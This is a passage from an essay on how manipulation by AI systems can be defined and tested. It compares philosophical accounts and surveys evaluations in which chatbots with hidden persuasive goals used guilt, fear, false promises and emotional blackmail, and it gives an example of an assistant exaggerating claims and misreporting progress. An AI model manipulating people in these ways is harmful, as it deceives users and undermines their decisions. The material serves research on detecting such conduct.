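Both cases fit the experiment's results. The worst case is far-fetched, because the message would have to put off some people who would endorse running while attracting everyone who wouldn't, but a proof would have to rule it out. Following the same people through all three stages would help, but their early answers might influence their later ones, and they would have seen the message before reaching semi-ideal conditions. No researcher could ethically run such an experiment for Tonya's decision.

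The baseline is also hard to establish for someone who has used an assistant for years. Carroll and colleagues warn against treating a person's initial state as the baseline, because people change without being manipulated and many changes are good. They describe attempts to estimate how people would have changed without the system.

Semi-ideal conditions are harder still, because nobody can read all the public information about exercise. A researcher has to decide what to include and what to put first. If those decisions affect what Farah endorses, the researcher has influenced the standard for judging the assistant's influence. Checking that the presentation was fair would already require some idea of what counts as manipulating her.

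Even a rough version would take a lot of people's time. If 200 people each spent five hours considering one choice, that would take 1,000 hours, and 50 choices would take 50,000. Tarsney says that such evaluation is "not remotely realistic to do at scale". He estimates that testing one model would take at least thousands of hours, and developers can easily produce modified versions that behave differently.

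Tarsney proposes training other AI systems to identify misleading statements and add context. Researchers could train these "defensive systems" on a limited number of careful human studies, perhaps once for each generation of AI. This would spread the cost of the studies, but a verifier would need evidence that the defensive system correctly predicts what people would endorse. Tarsney also wants AI-generated content to carry a record of the model, the prompt and the unedited output. The prompt might show that someone had told Farah's assistant to exaggerate, but it wouldn't show what Farah would endorse.

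### Wishes about one's own wishes

Meta-preferences, which are people's wishes about their own wishes, might be a guide that is easier to use. Tonya wants to go back but wishes she didn't, and Farah wishes she enjoyed running. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers studying how AI changes people need to consider meta-preferences, along with preferences about preference change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that users often consent to a system changing what they like, so banning all such changes would be a mistake and the system should learn users' meta-preferences instead.

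Tonya's wish to stop wanting her partner supports Irving's aim, but not necessarily his methods. She might also wish that nobody would lie to her for her own good. A specification that respected both wishes would rule out his lie and might allow the photographs. The second wish comes close to refusing consent to being lied to, but nobody has asked her, so a system would have to infer it from behaviour, which is ambiguous evidence. Farah's delays, for example, might show that she lacks willpower, or that she cares less about fitness than she says.

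A system can also change people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about what to want. If an assistant makes Farah ashamed of resting, she might start wishing she wanted to run every day. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a forum post about AI alignment, argues that human goals are under-determined and can be manipulated, and that even true information can change what people want.

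The post considers a test similar to Tarsney's, in which an AI manipulates people if it pushes them away from the conclusions they would reach with unlimited time to reflect. It suggests that such reflection may not have a definite result, and that someone with infinite time might go mad. Tarsney requires only adequate time, which avoids the second problem but not the first.

One response is to limit how much a system may change people. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) calls this "bounded influence". It caps how far a system may shift someone's preferences from where they would be under a baseline policy, both in total and in any single step. Suppose the chance that Farah chooses to run on a free evening would rise to 25% under the baseline and to 70% with her assistant. A total cap of 30 percentage points would forbid this 45-point shift even if she wanted it, but would allow a 20-point shift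 towards a habit she would hate having.

The goal may be vague as well. For Farah, "getting fit" could mean running five kilometres, losing weight or lowering her blood pressure. An assistant that judged success by weight might encourage her to skip meals and still report that it was helping her reach her goal.

A person's goals can also conflict. Farah also wants to spend her evenings with her children. She might endorse running if she reads the medical evidence first, but endorse staying at home if she thinks about her children first. In that case, the message that got her out of the house led her towards one choice she would endorse and away from another.

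A developer could count an assistant's message as manipulative only if the user would reject its result whether she first considered running or staying at home. The assistant could then steer her either way whenever she was torn. If rejecting the result under at least one order were enough, the assistant couldn't lead her to either option, and even honest advice could count as manipulation whenever it changed her choice.

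## Definitions used in AI research and testing

Tarsney's standard would be slow and expensive to test. Researchers who test AI systems have mostly chosen definitions that are cheaper to apply, often combining parts of several philosophical accounts. Because these definitions differ, the same system can count as manipulative in one test and harmless in another.

### Two early proposals

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, proposed a definition for AI systems that act only by producing text. A message is manipulative if the person responds in a way that benefits the system, and if at least one of these things caused the response:

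- The message bypassed the person's rational deliberation.
- The person adopted a faulty mental state.
- The person was under pressure, because the system would impose a cost if they refused.

The first cause comes from the bypassing-reason account. The second matches the norm-deviation account, since nobody has to regard the mental state as faulty. The third covers the kind of pressure that Dunstan set aside.

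Suppose a chatbot takes Irving's place, and its developer rewards it for every week that Tonya stays away from her partner. Its lie about the partner is manipulative because it gives her a false belief. Its threat to end its friendship with her is manipulative too, although none of the four philosophical accounts clearly covers it.

Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition of manipulation may be too broad, which they call a notable drawback. It covers pictures of the dangers of smoking, which they accept because they would rather know about such influence even when it helps people. It also covers stories that play on emotions and jokes that briefly plant a false belief, though they think some entertainment might fall outside the definition if the system made clear that it was entertaining people.

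These definitions require a benefit to the system to separate manipulation from error. A human manipulator's gain is often unclear, but developers usually know what they trained a system to maximise. Oddly, though, the requirement can classify the same act differently depending on the system's rewards. If a registry's chatbot ticks the "donor" box in advance, the ticked box can be manipulative when the chatbot earns a reward for each registration. It probably isn't when the chatbot earns rewards only for accurate answers, though it affects people in the same way.

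Carroll and colleagues point out that a system can learn manipulation by imitating its training data, not only from its reward. They describe four elements that a definition might include (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) but don't commit to a single definition.

One suggested way to find incentives is to draw a diagram with arrows from the system's actions to its reward. The system has an incentive to influence people if a path runs through what they believe, feel or do. For example, a video app's choice of clip might change a viewer's mood, which affects how long she watches, which determines the app's reward.

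They come close to Susser and colleagues on covertness, arguing that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully agree to it and coerced if they don't. Amara's shopping delay would then be persuasion, but open nagging could count as coercion, as on Bělohrad's view.

### Why intent is hard to attribute

A system with an incentive to manipulate may never act on it, perhaps because it was not trained enough to discover that manipulation is useful. A system can also do something manipulative by chance while trying out different actions. Carroll and colleagues use intent to distinguish accidental manipulation from systematic manipulation. On their definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They stress that having intent in this sense implies nothing about the system's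 moral status and doesn't excuse its designers.

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner offer one way to define intent more precisely. Roughly, a system intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and had no option with a higher expected value according to its own goals and model of the world.

Suppose Farah's assistant could tell her that exercise will give her more energy in three days or in four weeks. It predicts that she would be 55% likely to go running if it says three days and 40% likely if it says four weeks. It says three days, which is an exaggeration. The assistant intended the exaggeration if its goal is to get her running, but not if its goal is to give accurate answers and an unreliable website misled it. The message is the same in both cases, so a tester has to know the assistant's goal and predictions, and can't simply look up either one in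 a language model. Kenton and colleagues note that asking the system wouldn't be enough, because we don't know whether to trust its answer.

Another approach is to change the consequences of an action and see whether the system adapts. A tester could tell the assistant that Farah distrusts promises of quick results. If it switches to an exaggeration that suits her better, it is behaving as if it were trying to get her to run. If it repeats the three-day claim, it may only be copying. One trial would prove little, since the system might have learned each response separately. Carroll and colleagues add that a system may not divide up the world as people do, so its planning might change someone's mind without appearing to aim at that.

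A developer can avoid these difficulties by leaving intent out of the definition, but then has to count accidents as manipulation. The trickery account doesn't allow this because it requires intent.

### Google DeepMind's evaluation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI system's output as manipulative if it is likely to shape people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, if it does so by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, and if this is likely to make their decision-making worse or less autonomous. The paper quotes co-author Daniel Susser's definition of manipulation as covert influence, but its own definition doesn't require influence to be hidden.

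The word "likely" means that an attempt can count even if it fails. The definition also allows for emotion, because El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good reasoning takes relevant feelings into account. They acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation often occur together, as when a fitness coach cites proven health benefits while shaming a client about their body.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, built on this framework to test a model with human volunteers. They define manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening someone's ability to reason. They treat nudging as a separate kind of influence, so their definition excludes defaults. The EU's AI Act is narrower in a different way, because it prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers could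 not ethically inflict such harm on volunteers.

The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each person considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, and rated their view from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned them to one of three groups:

- People in the comparison group read cards that favoured one side.
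- Others talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal of promoting one side, with instructions not to deceive them or invent misinformation.
- Others talked to a chatbot that had the same kind of hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.

The conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards people rated their view again and chose whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment. At the end, the researchers explained that the funds, supplements and charities were fictitious.

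The table covers people who began by disagreeing with the side that the cards or chatbot favoured, and gives the share who changed sides.

| | Read cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot also told to use manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy and investment studies, both chatbots changed more minds than the cards did. Telling a chatbot to manipulate made no significant difference in those studies, but it did in the health study. Petition signing followed the same pattern as the policy results, with rates of 34% after the cards, 39% after the chatbot with only a hidden goal and 40% after the chatbot told to manipulate.

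For the policy conversations only, the researchers also counted how often the chatbot used any of eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and social pressure. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of responses when the chatbot was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it wasn't. So the instructions more than tripled the use of these tactics but hardly affected how many people changed sides. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. This doesn't prove that they backfire, because the chatbot may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

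Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of changed minds "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments could also have changed people's minds. A group whose chatbot openly argued for one side would have helped separate the effect of the hidden goal from that of conversation. The results also differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States, so a result from one country is weak evidence about another.

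The list of tactics treats fear and guilt differently, which the overall definition doesn't reveal. An appeal to fear counts as manipulative only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, so an accurate photograph of a diseased lung doesn't count. An appeal to guilt includes making someone feel that they are acting badly by *not* doing something, even if they really are acting badly. A chatbot that truthfully told Owen's neighbour that his loud music was keeping a baby awake could therefore be using a manipulative tactic. In effect, the researchers apply something close to the norm-deviation account to fear and a broader rule to guilt.

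### Three more tests from 2026

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, define manipulation as "hidden influence that exploits vulnerabilities" in people's beliefs, desires or emotions. Using their framework, PUPPET, they look for hiddenness, exploited weaknesses and personalisation, but they don't require all three or set a minimum number. They ask separately whether the manipulation is wrong, so a chatbot that secretly steers someone towards a healthier life can still be manipulating them.

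In one study, researchers had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden goal harmful to the user, and others had one meant to help. The researchers measured how much people's beliefs changed, then tested whether earlier manipulation detectors could predict the changes from the conversations.

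The manipulation detectors mostly couldn't predict how much people changed their minds. The detector from MentalManip, a collection of labelled film dialogue, had a correlation of −0.022 with the size of the change, practically zero. The only score with a significant correlation, at 0.137, was a rating of how *persuasive* the chatbot was. Failing to predict the change isn't necessarily a fault in the detectors, because on the trickery account a failed attempt is still manipulative, and people can change their minds a great deal after hearing an honest argument.

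*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as strategic, covert influence that "interferes with, overrides, or bypasses" deliberation. Because interference is enough, the definition covers a chatbot that confuses someone into deliberating badly. The study tested 13 models in 1,000 invented scenarios. GPT-4o played the user for four turns, and another copy of GPT-4o scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 strategies, such as flattery, fabrication and emotional blackmail.

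Four of the models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2) had average total scores above 30 points. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its average score fell by 1.41 points for encouraging dependence and by 1.03 for emotional blackmail, but its scores for some other strategies, including obfuscation, rose.

The judge in this test read the model's written reasoning as well as its replies. That brings the test closer to the trickery account, since two identical replies can get different scores if the reasoning behind one reveals a plan to mislead. But the model also produces the written reasoning, so the earlier doubt about trusting a system's account of itself still applies.

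Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, make "no claims about model intentions". They define manipulation as influence that distorts, withholds or structures information so that the target can't make an informed decision. They say they follow Akbulut and colleagues, but their definition drops the word "deliberately". They ran 13,590 scenarios with six models in six settings, and ranked the models in each setting by how manipulative they were.

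Across the first five settings, the rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation between two rankings of 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. The model that did most to mislead jurors in a debate was the least misleading when it had to sell a product.

Zaman and colleagues conclude that models have no stable tendency to manipulate. That may be right, but their measures also differ a lot between settings. In the sales setting, they count misleading or false answers to five factual questions. In a game about a shared pool of money, they count how much a player keeps, so a player could get the worst possible score by keeping everything, without influencing anyone. In a hiring committee, they use the ratings a biased member gives in private before the discussion starts. The last two measures may reflect selfishness or bias, but neither trait is manipulation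 on any of the four philosophical accounts. The correlations are also very imprecise because they are based on only six models.

### The four cases again

Suppose a chatbot ticks the donor box in advance, shows a smoker an accurate photograph of a diseased lung, delays Amara's purchases because she asked it to, and tells Tonya the lie that Irving told about her partner. For the first row, suppose also that each of these actions increases the chatbot's reward.

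| | Donor box | Lung photograph | Amara's delay | Lie to Tonya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Manipulative if it bypasses deliberation | Manipulative | Manipulative if the ten-minute wait counts as pressure | Manipulative |
| El-Sayed and colleagues | Manipulative if it exploits inertia and makes decisions worse | Not manipulative if the fear helps the smoker decide | Not manipulative if it helps her decide | Manipulative |
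| Shen and colleagues | Undetermined until they say how many features are needed | Undetermined, since it is open but works on emotion | Probably not manipulative | Probably manipulative, though well meant |
| Yue and colleagues | Manipulative if it is covert and interferes with deliberation | Not manipulative, because it is open | Not manipulative, because she knows about it | Manipulative |
| Zaman and colleagues | Manipulative if it leaves people uninformed | Not manipulative unless it misleads | Not manipulative | Manipulative |

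The lie is likely to get the same verdict under all five definitions, so a test made up only of such lies couldn't distinguish between them.

The definitions differ most clearly on the photograph. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper about an interface for exposing manipulative tactics, uses emotional framing as its example of influence that doesn't depend on the merits of an argument. El-Sayed and colleagues would reply that an emotion can be relevant to the merits. The American judges who ruled on cigarette packets disagreed about the same question.

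### Do raters agree?

A definition is hard to use if two careful people apply it to the same message and get different answers. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to count tactics in their policy conversations. Their study gives the most useful evidence on this problem because they checked the model's judgments against those of human raters.

The first test used clear examples that experts in manipulation and persuasion had labelled, and the model judge agreed with the experts 94.8% of the time. The second test used harder examples, drawn from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Two people labelled each one, and the judge matched the human labels only 57.3% of the time.

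In a smaller exercise with some of the hard examples, they measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.15 between experts and the judge, and −0.046, slightly worse than chance, between experts and laypeople. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge has learned a more stable idea of the tactics than laypeople have. But 0.15 is also close to chance, so the experts' labels are weak evidence that the judge is accurate on hard cases.

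Raters do seem to disagree mainly on borderline examples. The researchers' selection probably exaggerates the problem, since it included no obviously harmless responses on which everyone could agree. They report figures only for all eight tactics combined, so we can't tell whether guilt and fear cause more disagreement than, for example, false promises. That wouldn't be surprising, since raters have to decide how much fear is excessive.

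When a tactic is rare, even a low error rate can make it look much more common. The researchers' figures for the clear examples imply that the judge wrongly flagged between 4% and 5% of the harmless ones. If it made errors at the same rates on 1,000 responses, 50 of which contained a tactic, it would correctly flag about 47 and wrongly flag about 44. It would then report a rate of 9% when the true rate was 5%. The chatbot without instructions to manipulate had a reported rate of 8.8%. Its true rate could be much lower, though the judge may have made fewer mistakes on real conversations if most harmless responses were obviously harmless.

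Yue and colleagues also used human raters. Fourteen people scored 1,680 conversations, with two of them independently scoring each one. Zaman and colleagues instead used fixed rules, such as counting a bargainer as lying when it overstates what something is worth to it by more than 10%. Anyone who applies that rule correctly gets the same answer, but people can still disagree about whether it measures manipulation.

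### A developer's written rule

Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all mentioned manipulation, or something close to it, in public documents about their models.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, combines three tests. Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. It should appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Influencing someone in a way Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing is a sign that something has gone wrong.

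The first test comes from the bypassing-reason account, and the second is close to the norm-deviation account. The third resembles the covert-influence account, but it depends on whether Claude would be willing to reveal the influence rather than whether the person already knows about it.

These tests can conflict. The lung photograph is accurate and relevant, so it passes the second test. But Brewer and colleagues found that pictures like it work mainly by upsetting smokers, so it could fail the first. A pension default can also fail the first test if it works through inertia, even if the employer would happily explain it to anyone who asked.

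A letter like the charity's appeal about Rokia passes the second test if everything in it is true and the reader's pity is appropriate. But if explaining how the letter works would halve donations, the fundraiser may not want to explain it, and her reluctance would be a warning sign under the third test. She might be reluctant because she is doing something shady, or only because children will go hungry if she explains it.

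"Accurate" also needs a definition. Tom's stories about plane crashes would be allowed if it means only that the facts are true, but probably not if it means that the emotion is in proportion to the facts.

The disclosure test is useful to testers because they can ask a model to explain how it tried to influence someone, then show that person the explanation. But a model could pass by inventing a harmless explanation. A model with no reluctance to disclose anything would also pass, however it treated people. This limitation is reasonable in a document meant to guide a model's judgement, but it would be a serious gap in a specification.

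### What a good score leaves untested

Akbulut and colleagues chose their eight tactics after consulting experts about the most important threats to people's autonomy, so the list was not meant to be complete. A model could use none of the eight in 10,000 conversations and still tell Rosa that the state guaranteed her bank account when it had information to the contrary, because a false statement counts only if it is a false promise or fits one of the other tactics. It could also flatter people, leave out an important drawback or ask the same question every morning until they gave in.

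A seller that answered all five of Zaman and colleagues' questions truthfully would get a perfect score even if it made the buyer feel guilty for wasting its time. On Yue and colleagues' test, a model could do well because GPT-4o, playing the user, didn't react as a lonely or frightened person would. Their scenarios also last only four turns, so they can't measure the effects of talking to the same assistant every day for a year.

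A chatbot that left people's beliefs unchanged in an experiment like Shen and colleagues' might still have tried to manipulate them and failed. It might also have succeeded without changing any belief, as Hansel did when he sulked. Gretel knew both before and after that it was her turn to choose the restaurant, so she would have given the same slider rating for that belief both times.

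## Can the definitions be combined or replaced by one?

Each of these tests misses something another would catch, so a developer might try applying all four philosophical accounts at once. The table lists their verdicts on the ordinary cases, and its headings give the information each account needs. "Open" means the verdict depends on a detail nobody has specified yet.

| | Covert-influence account (the target's awareness) | Bypassing-reason account (the causal route) | Trickery account (the influencer's beliefs and aims) | Norm-deviation account (a standard of correctness) |
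|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ-donor default | Open: do people know about it? | Open: how much of its effect is inertia? | Open: does the registry want people to overlook something relevant? | Open: does it leave anyone with a false belief? |
| Photograph of a diseased lung | Open: how well must the smoker understand its effect on him? | Open: does fear count as deliberation? | Open: does the official think the fear is fitting? | Open: how much fear is fitting? |
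| Shopping delay that Amara asked for | No | Open: does she think during the wait, or just lose the urge? | No | No |
| Shopping delay that she discovers in June and approves | Open: could she easily have found out sooner? | Open: does she think during the wait, or just lose the urge? | Open: what did the company want her to believe? | Open: what did she believe? |
| Irving's lie about Tonya's partner | Open: must she know how it works on her? | No | Yes | Yes |
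| Irving's threat to end the friendship | No | No | Open: does he think the friendship deserves that much weight? | Open: does it deserve that much weight? |

Only 8 of the 24 verdicts are settled. Some of the open questions concern facts, such as what the company wanted Amara to believe, and an investigator could try to find out. Others arise from gaps in the definitions. For example, someone has to decide whether "deliberation" covers fear, because no study of smokers will settle that.

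The accounts also need different evidence, so a tester who had Irving's diary but couldn't speak to Tonya could probably apply only the trickery account.

### Filling in the details

To find out whether any two accounts are really the same, we need cases with no open questions. Suppose an influence counts as hidden when the target doesn't roughly understand how it works and couldn't easily find out. Suppose also that feelings count as deliberation, and that an influence bypasses reason when more than half of its effect does. We can then fill in the cases like this:

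- **Explained default:** The registry writes to everyone about the donor default and why people tend to leave it alone. Most of them still never get round to choosing. The registry thinks donation is right for them, and nobody ends up with a false belief.
- **Photograph meant to terrify:** An official thinks smokers are frightened enough already but wants to terrify them anyway. She has misjudged them, and the photograph brings their fear to the right level.
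- **Photograph of a rare cancer:** An official sincerely thinks the cancer is common. Her photograph makes smokers far too worried about it.
- **Unannounced delay:** The app slows Amara's purchases without telling her. She uses the wait to think again and never wonders what causes it.
- **Requested delay:** Amara asked for the delay and uses it to think again.
- **Lie:** Irving tells Tonya that her partner has moved another woman in.
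- **Threat:** Irving says he will end the friendship if she goes back. Tonya gives the friendship the weight it deserves, and he thinks so too.

The next table, and the tests of combinations that follow it, are original analysis, except for arguments credited to named writers.

| | Covert influence | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Norm deviation | Any of the four ("or") | All four ("and") | At least two |
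|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained default | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Photograph meant to terrify | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Photograph of a rare cancer | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Unannounced delay | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Requested delay | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Lie | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Threat | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

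The explained default, the two photographs and the unannounced delay each count as manipulation on only one of the four accounts, a different one each time. So no two accounts agree on every case, and a system that provably avoided manipulation as any three accounts define it could still manipulate people as the fourth defines it. If we decided that feelings don't count as deliberation, both photographs would also bypass reason, but the accounts would all still differ.

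### "Or", "and" and voting

The "or" definition counts five of the seven cases as manipulation. Kenton and colleagues chose a definition of this form for the sake of safety. But as Klenk points out, it has all the false positives of its parts. If the covert-influence account wrongly flags the nurse assisting at an operation, and the norm-deviation account wrongly flags a sincere scholar with a mistaken theory of medicine, the "or" definition flags both.

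Suppose each of the four accounts wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages. Combining them with "or" flags a message if any one of them does. The combined test would wrongly flag 5% of harmless messages if the accounts all make the same mistakes, about 18.5% if their mistakes are independent, and 20% if their mistakes never overlap.

Klenk adds a practical problem. A measure against one part of the definition, such as a disclaimer about hidden influence, may do nothing about the other parts, so a company that said it had "reduced manipulation" would have to specify which kind.

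Even a definition that joins the four accounts with "or" would miss Irving's threat, because none of them counts it as manipulation. Joel Rudinow proposed a definition that could cover such cases in 1978, in one of the first philosophical papers on manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defined it as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. The threat would then count if Irving was exploiting a weakness that he thought would leave Tonya unable to resist.

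The "and" definition has the opposite fault, because it excludes any influence that even one account doesn't count as manipulation. A company that makes a subscription exhausting to cancel can exploit its customers openly, and the "and" definition never counts this as manipulation, since the customers know what is happening. It also excludes Irving's lie, because the lie works through Tonya's deliberation. If each account identifies 80% of real manipulation and their misses are independent, the "and" definition identifies only about 41%.

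Philosophers have tried smaller combinations. Greenspan describes manipulation as having "a foot in" both coercion and deception, but the encyclopedia objects that peer pressure can occur without deception, and misdirection without pressure. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, considers requiring both a faulty process of influence and a faulty outcome. He rejects this as too demanding because some of his examples of manipulation lack one or the other.

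A vote among the definitions avoids both extremes, but it counts some faults twice. An ordinary successful lie gets two votes, one each from the trickery and norm-deviation accounts, while the explained default gets only one, however strong its effect.

A weighted score could correct for this if anyone knew the weights. Let each account's verdict v be 1 for manipulation and 0 otherwise, and flag a case when

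w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + w₄v₄ ≥ 0.5.

If each of the four accounts gets a weight of 0.25, the score flags only the lie. If the covert-influence account gets 0.5 and the others share the rest equally, the score flags the lie and the unannounced delay. If the trickery account gets the 0.5 instead, the score flags the lie and the photograph meant to terrify. None of the accounts provides a basis for choosing the weights, because each is meant to be a complete definition by itself.

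### An answer with three values

A more cautious rule could classify a case as manipulative when all four accounts classify it that way, as not manipulative when all four rule manipulation out, and as undecided otherwise. Under this rule, the requested delay and Irving's threat would not be manipulative, and the other five cases would be undecided. Applied to the original descriptions, which leave details open, the rule would leave all six rows undecided.

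Agreement among the four accounts isn't very reassuring either. The encyclopedia's opening list of manipulative tactics includes threatening to withdraw a friendship, which is commonly called emotional blackmail.

The bigger problem is that a developer has to decide whether the product may do the undecided things. If it may not, the rule forbids everything that any account calls manipulative, which is the "or" definition. If it may, the rule forbids only what all four call manipulative, which is the "and" definition. The developer could send undecided cases to human reviewers, but Akbulut and colleagues' raters agreed little better than chance on these borderline cases.

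### Noggle's Mistake Account

Noggle proposes the Mistake Account as a single definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it as the view that manipulation is influence that operates by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty belief, a faulty emotion, or akrasia, which means acting against your own better judgement. Sarah made this last kind of mistake when she meant to drink less but gave in to Percy, even if she believed nothing false.

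The account handles Amara's case well. Her late-night purchases are the akratic choices, so a delay that prevents them isn't manipulation, but a one-tap button designed to exploit them might be. The account treats people affected by the explained default differently, because someone who wants to opt out but keeps putting it off is acting against her own judgement, while someone who doesn't mind being a donor isn't.

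Cohen doubts that pressure has to cause a mistake. In an example he takes from Anne Barnhill, a couple are arguing about whether to go camping when one of them calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?", and the children cheer. The other parent now rightly judges that going is better than disappointing them. This looks like manipulation, but giving in is sensible and doesn't go against the parent's better judgment.

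In another of his examples, a friend is dithering between two options. You know she will end up choosing x, which is better by her own standards, so you pressure her by hurrying and irritating her until she shouts that she'll choose x.

A defender could reply that the camping enthusiast changed the situation rather than the other parent's mind. Noggle's 1996 paper excluded such influence. But that exclusion would now rule out most nudges and much software design, and Cohen notes that Noggle has since applied his view to the cafeteria. A shopping app could easily copy the camping trick by showing a toy to a child before the parent has agreed to buy it.

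Cohen also thinks that the cafeteria customer makes no mistake, because someone with only a few minutes for lunch can reasonably take the salad in front of them instead of searching for something slightly tastier. He reaches a similar verdict about a beggar who follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, then asks the father for money in front of his children. The father acts on his own values when he gives, but the beggar has chosen the moment very skillfully.

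These examples show that "manipulation" covers some influence that leaves people reasoning and choosing well. Someone who mainly wants to prevent errors could accept that and keep the Mistake Account, but would still have to say whose standard defines a mistake, as with Noggle's earlier definition.

### Klenk's indifference account

Klenk starts from why the influencer chose a particular method. On his account, manipulation aims to have an effect, but the influencer doesn't choose the method *because* it reveals reasons to the target. In Klenk's earlier paper, which calls this negligence, an influencer avoids manipulation only by meeting two conditions:

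- If the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
- The method the influencer chooses does reveal reasons to the target.

A method reveals reasons if it makes the target more likely to do what the reasons support, and to do it because she recognises them. A picture or a display of emotion can reveal reasons, just as an argument can. The influencer doesn't have to care about the target's goals, so a company that advertises a medicine by listing its real benefits isn't manipulating anyone just because it wants sales.

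Irving's lie violates the second condition. His threat violates the first if he would have used any means that kept Tonya away, so the indifference account can explain why emotional blackmail is manipulation, which the other four can't do.

| | Mistake Account | Indifference account |
|---|---|---|
| Explained default | Yes, for people who want to opt out but keep putting it off | Yes, if the registry chose it because it brings in donors |
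| Photograph meant to terrify | Depends on whose standard defines a mistake | Yes, if the official would have used anything frightening |
| Photograph of a rare cancer | Depends on whose standard defines a mistake | Probably not, if the official chose it to show smokers a real danger |
| Unannounced delay | No | No, if the company chose it to give Amara time to think |
| Requested delay | No | No, if the company chose it to give Amara time to think |
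| Lie | Yes | Yes |
| Threat | No | Yes, if Irving would have used anything that worked |

Most of the verdicts in the right-hand column depend on why the influencer chose a method. For software, Klenk suggests looking at the method's function instead of anyone's intention. On this view, a video app's "watch next" suggestion is manipulative if it is there to keep people watching and its function doesn't include revealing reasons.

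Klenk's initial idea is to test this by comparing what a system says with what it would have said if its aim had been to reveal reasons. Farah's assistant promised her more energy in three days. With that aim, it would presumably have said four weeks, and the difference would be a sign of indifference.

The comparison can flag harmless influence as manipulation, and it can miss real manipulation. A system that aims to reveal reasons could say many different things, so a difference might mean very little. The salesman who used a sound argument for a fridge only because it sold fridges would pass, since an honest adviser might have said exactly the same thing.

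A better test of the salesman's software would be to change the facts about the fridge. If the tester makes the fridge unreliable and the system keeps the same pitch, something other than the argument's soundness led it to use that pitch. If the pitch changes, that is some evidence of concern for reasons, although the system may only be avoiding refunds.

Klenk acknowledges that the account might make all generative AI manipulative, because a system that predicts text may be indifferent to reasons whatever it says. He admits that this would be unhelpful. A developer could never satisfy a specification based on such an account. The account also seems to make the interview suit manipulative, since people choose it for the impression it makes. Klenk can accept that, because he holds that an influence either is or isn't manipulation, while how bad it is depends on context. But a rule against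 all manipulation in this sense would forbid the suit.

### Doing without a definition

Because so many definitions have failed, some philosophers have concluded that manipulation has no single definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this view to Felicia Ackerman, who argued in 1995 that "manipulation" is connected with deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and other features, but that no single one is necessary or sufficient.

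Cohen develops the idea in his 2025 book. He thinks "manipulation" is a cluster concept, so cases count as manipulation to the extent that they resemble the clearest examples, and there is no sharp boundary between manipulation and other influence. The resemblance depends on features such as whether the influencer gets into the target's head, exploits a psychological weakness or hides something, and on how far the influence departs from what people would expect in that situation. The metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism connects these features.

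In one argument, Cohen compares two versions of a case. David truthfully tells Dina that a party will be good for her career, while hoping that she will bring a friend he likes. Cohen thinks David manipulated Dina if he approached her, knowing that she was interested in him, but not if she had asked him whether to go. The advice and the ulterior motive are the same in both versions, and we would not learn from any definition to check who started the conversation. Cohen concludes that we use definitions correctly only because we already have some understanding of manipulation.

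This seems right about ordinary usage, and it may help explain why raters disagree about hard cases. But it doesn't give a verifier anything to compute. Turning Cohen's features into a score with a threshold would require a weight for each one, but he supplies none and believes that their importance changes with the context. His view would also make a total ban undesirable. He argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, because it includes the small tactics people use to calm someone's insecurities or smooth over an awkward moment.

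Others think we can do without an exact definition, whether or not one exists. The encyclopedia cites Sophie Gibert's 2023 argument that we can answer important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. Barnhill suggested in 2022 that applied ethicists identify the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint, then ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. In 2025 Sunstein proposed a legal right against certain kinds of manipulation, and he thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose.

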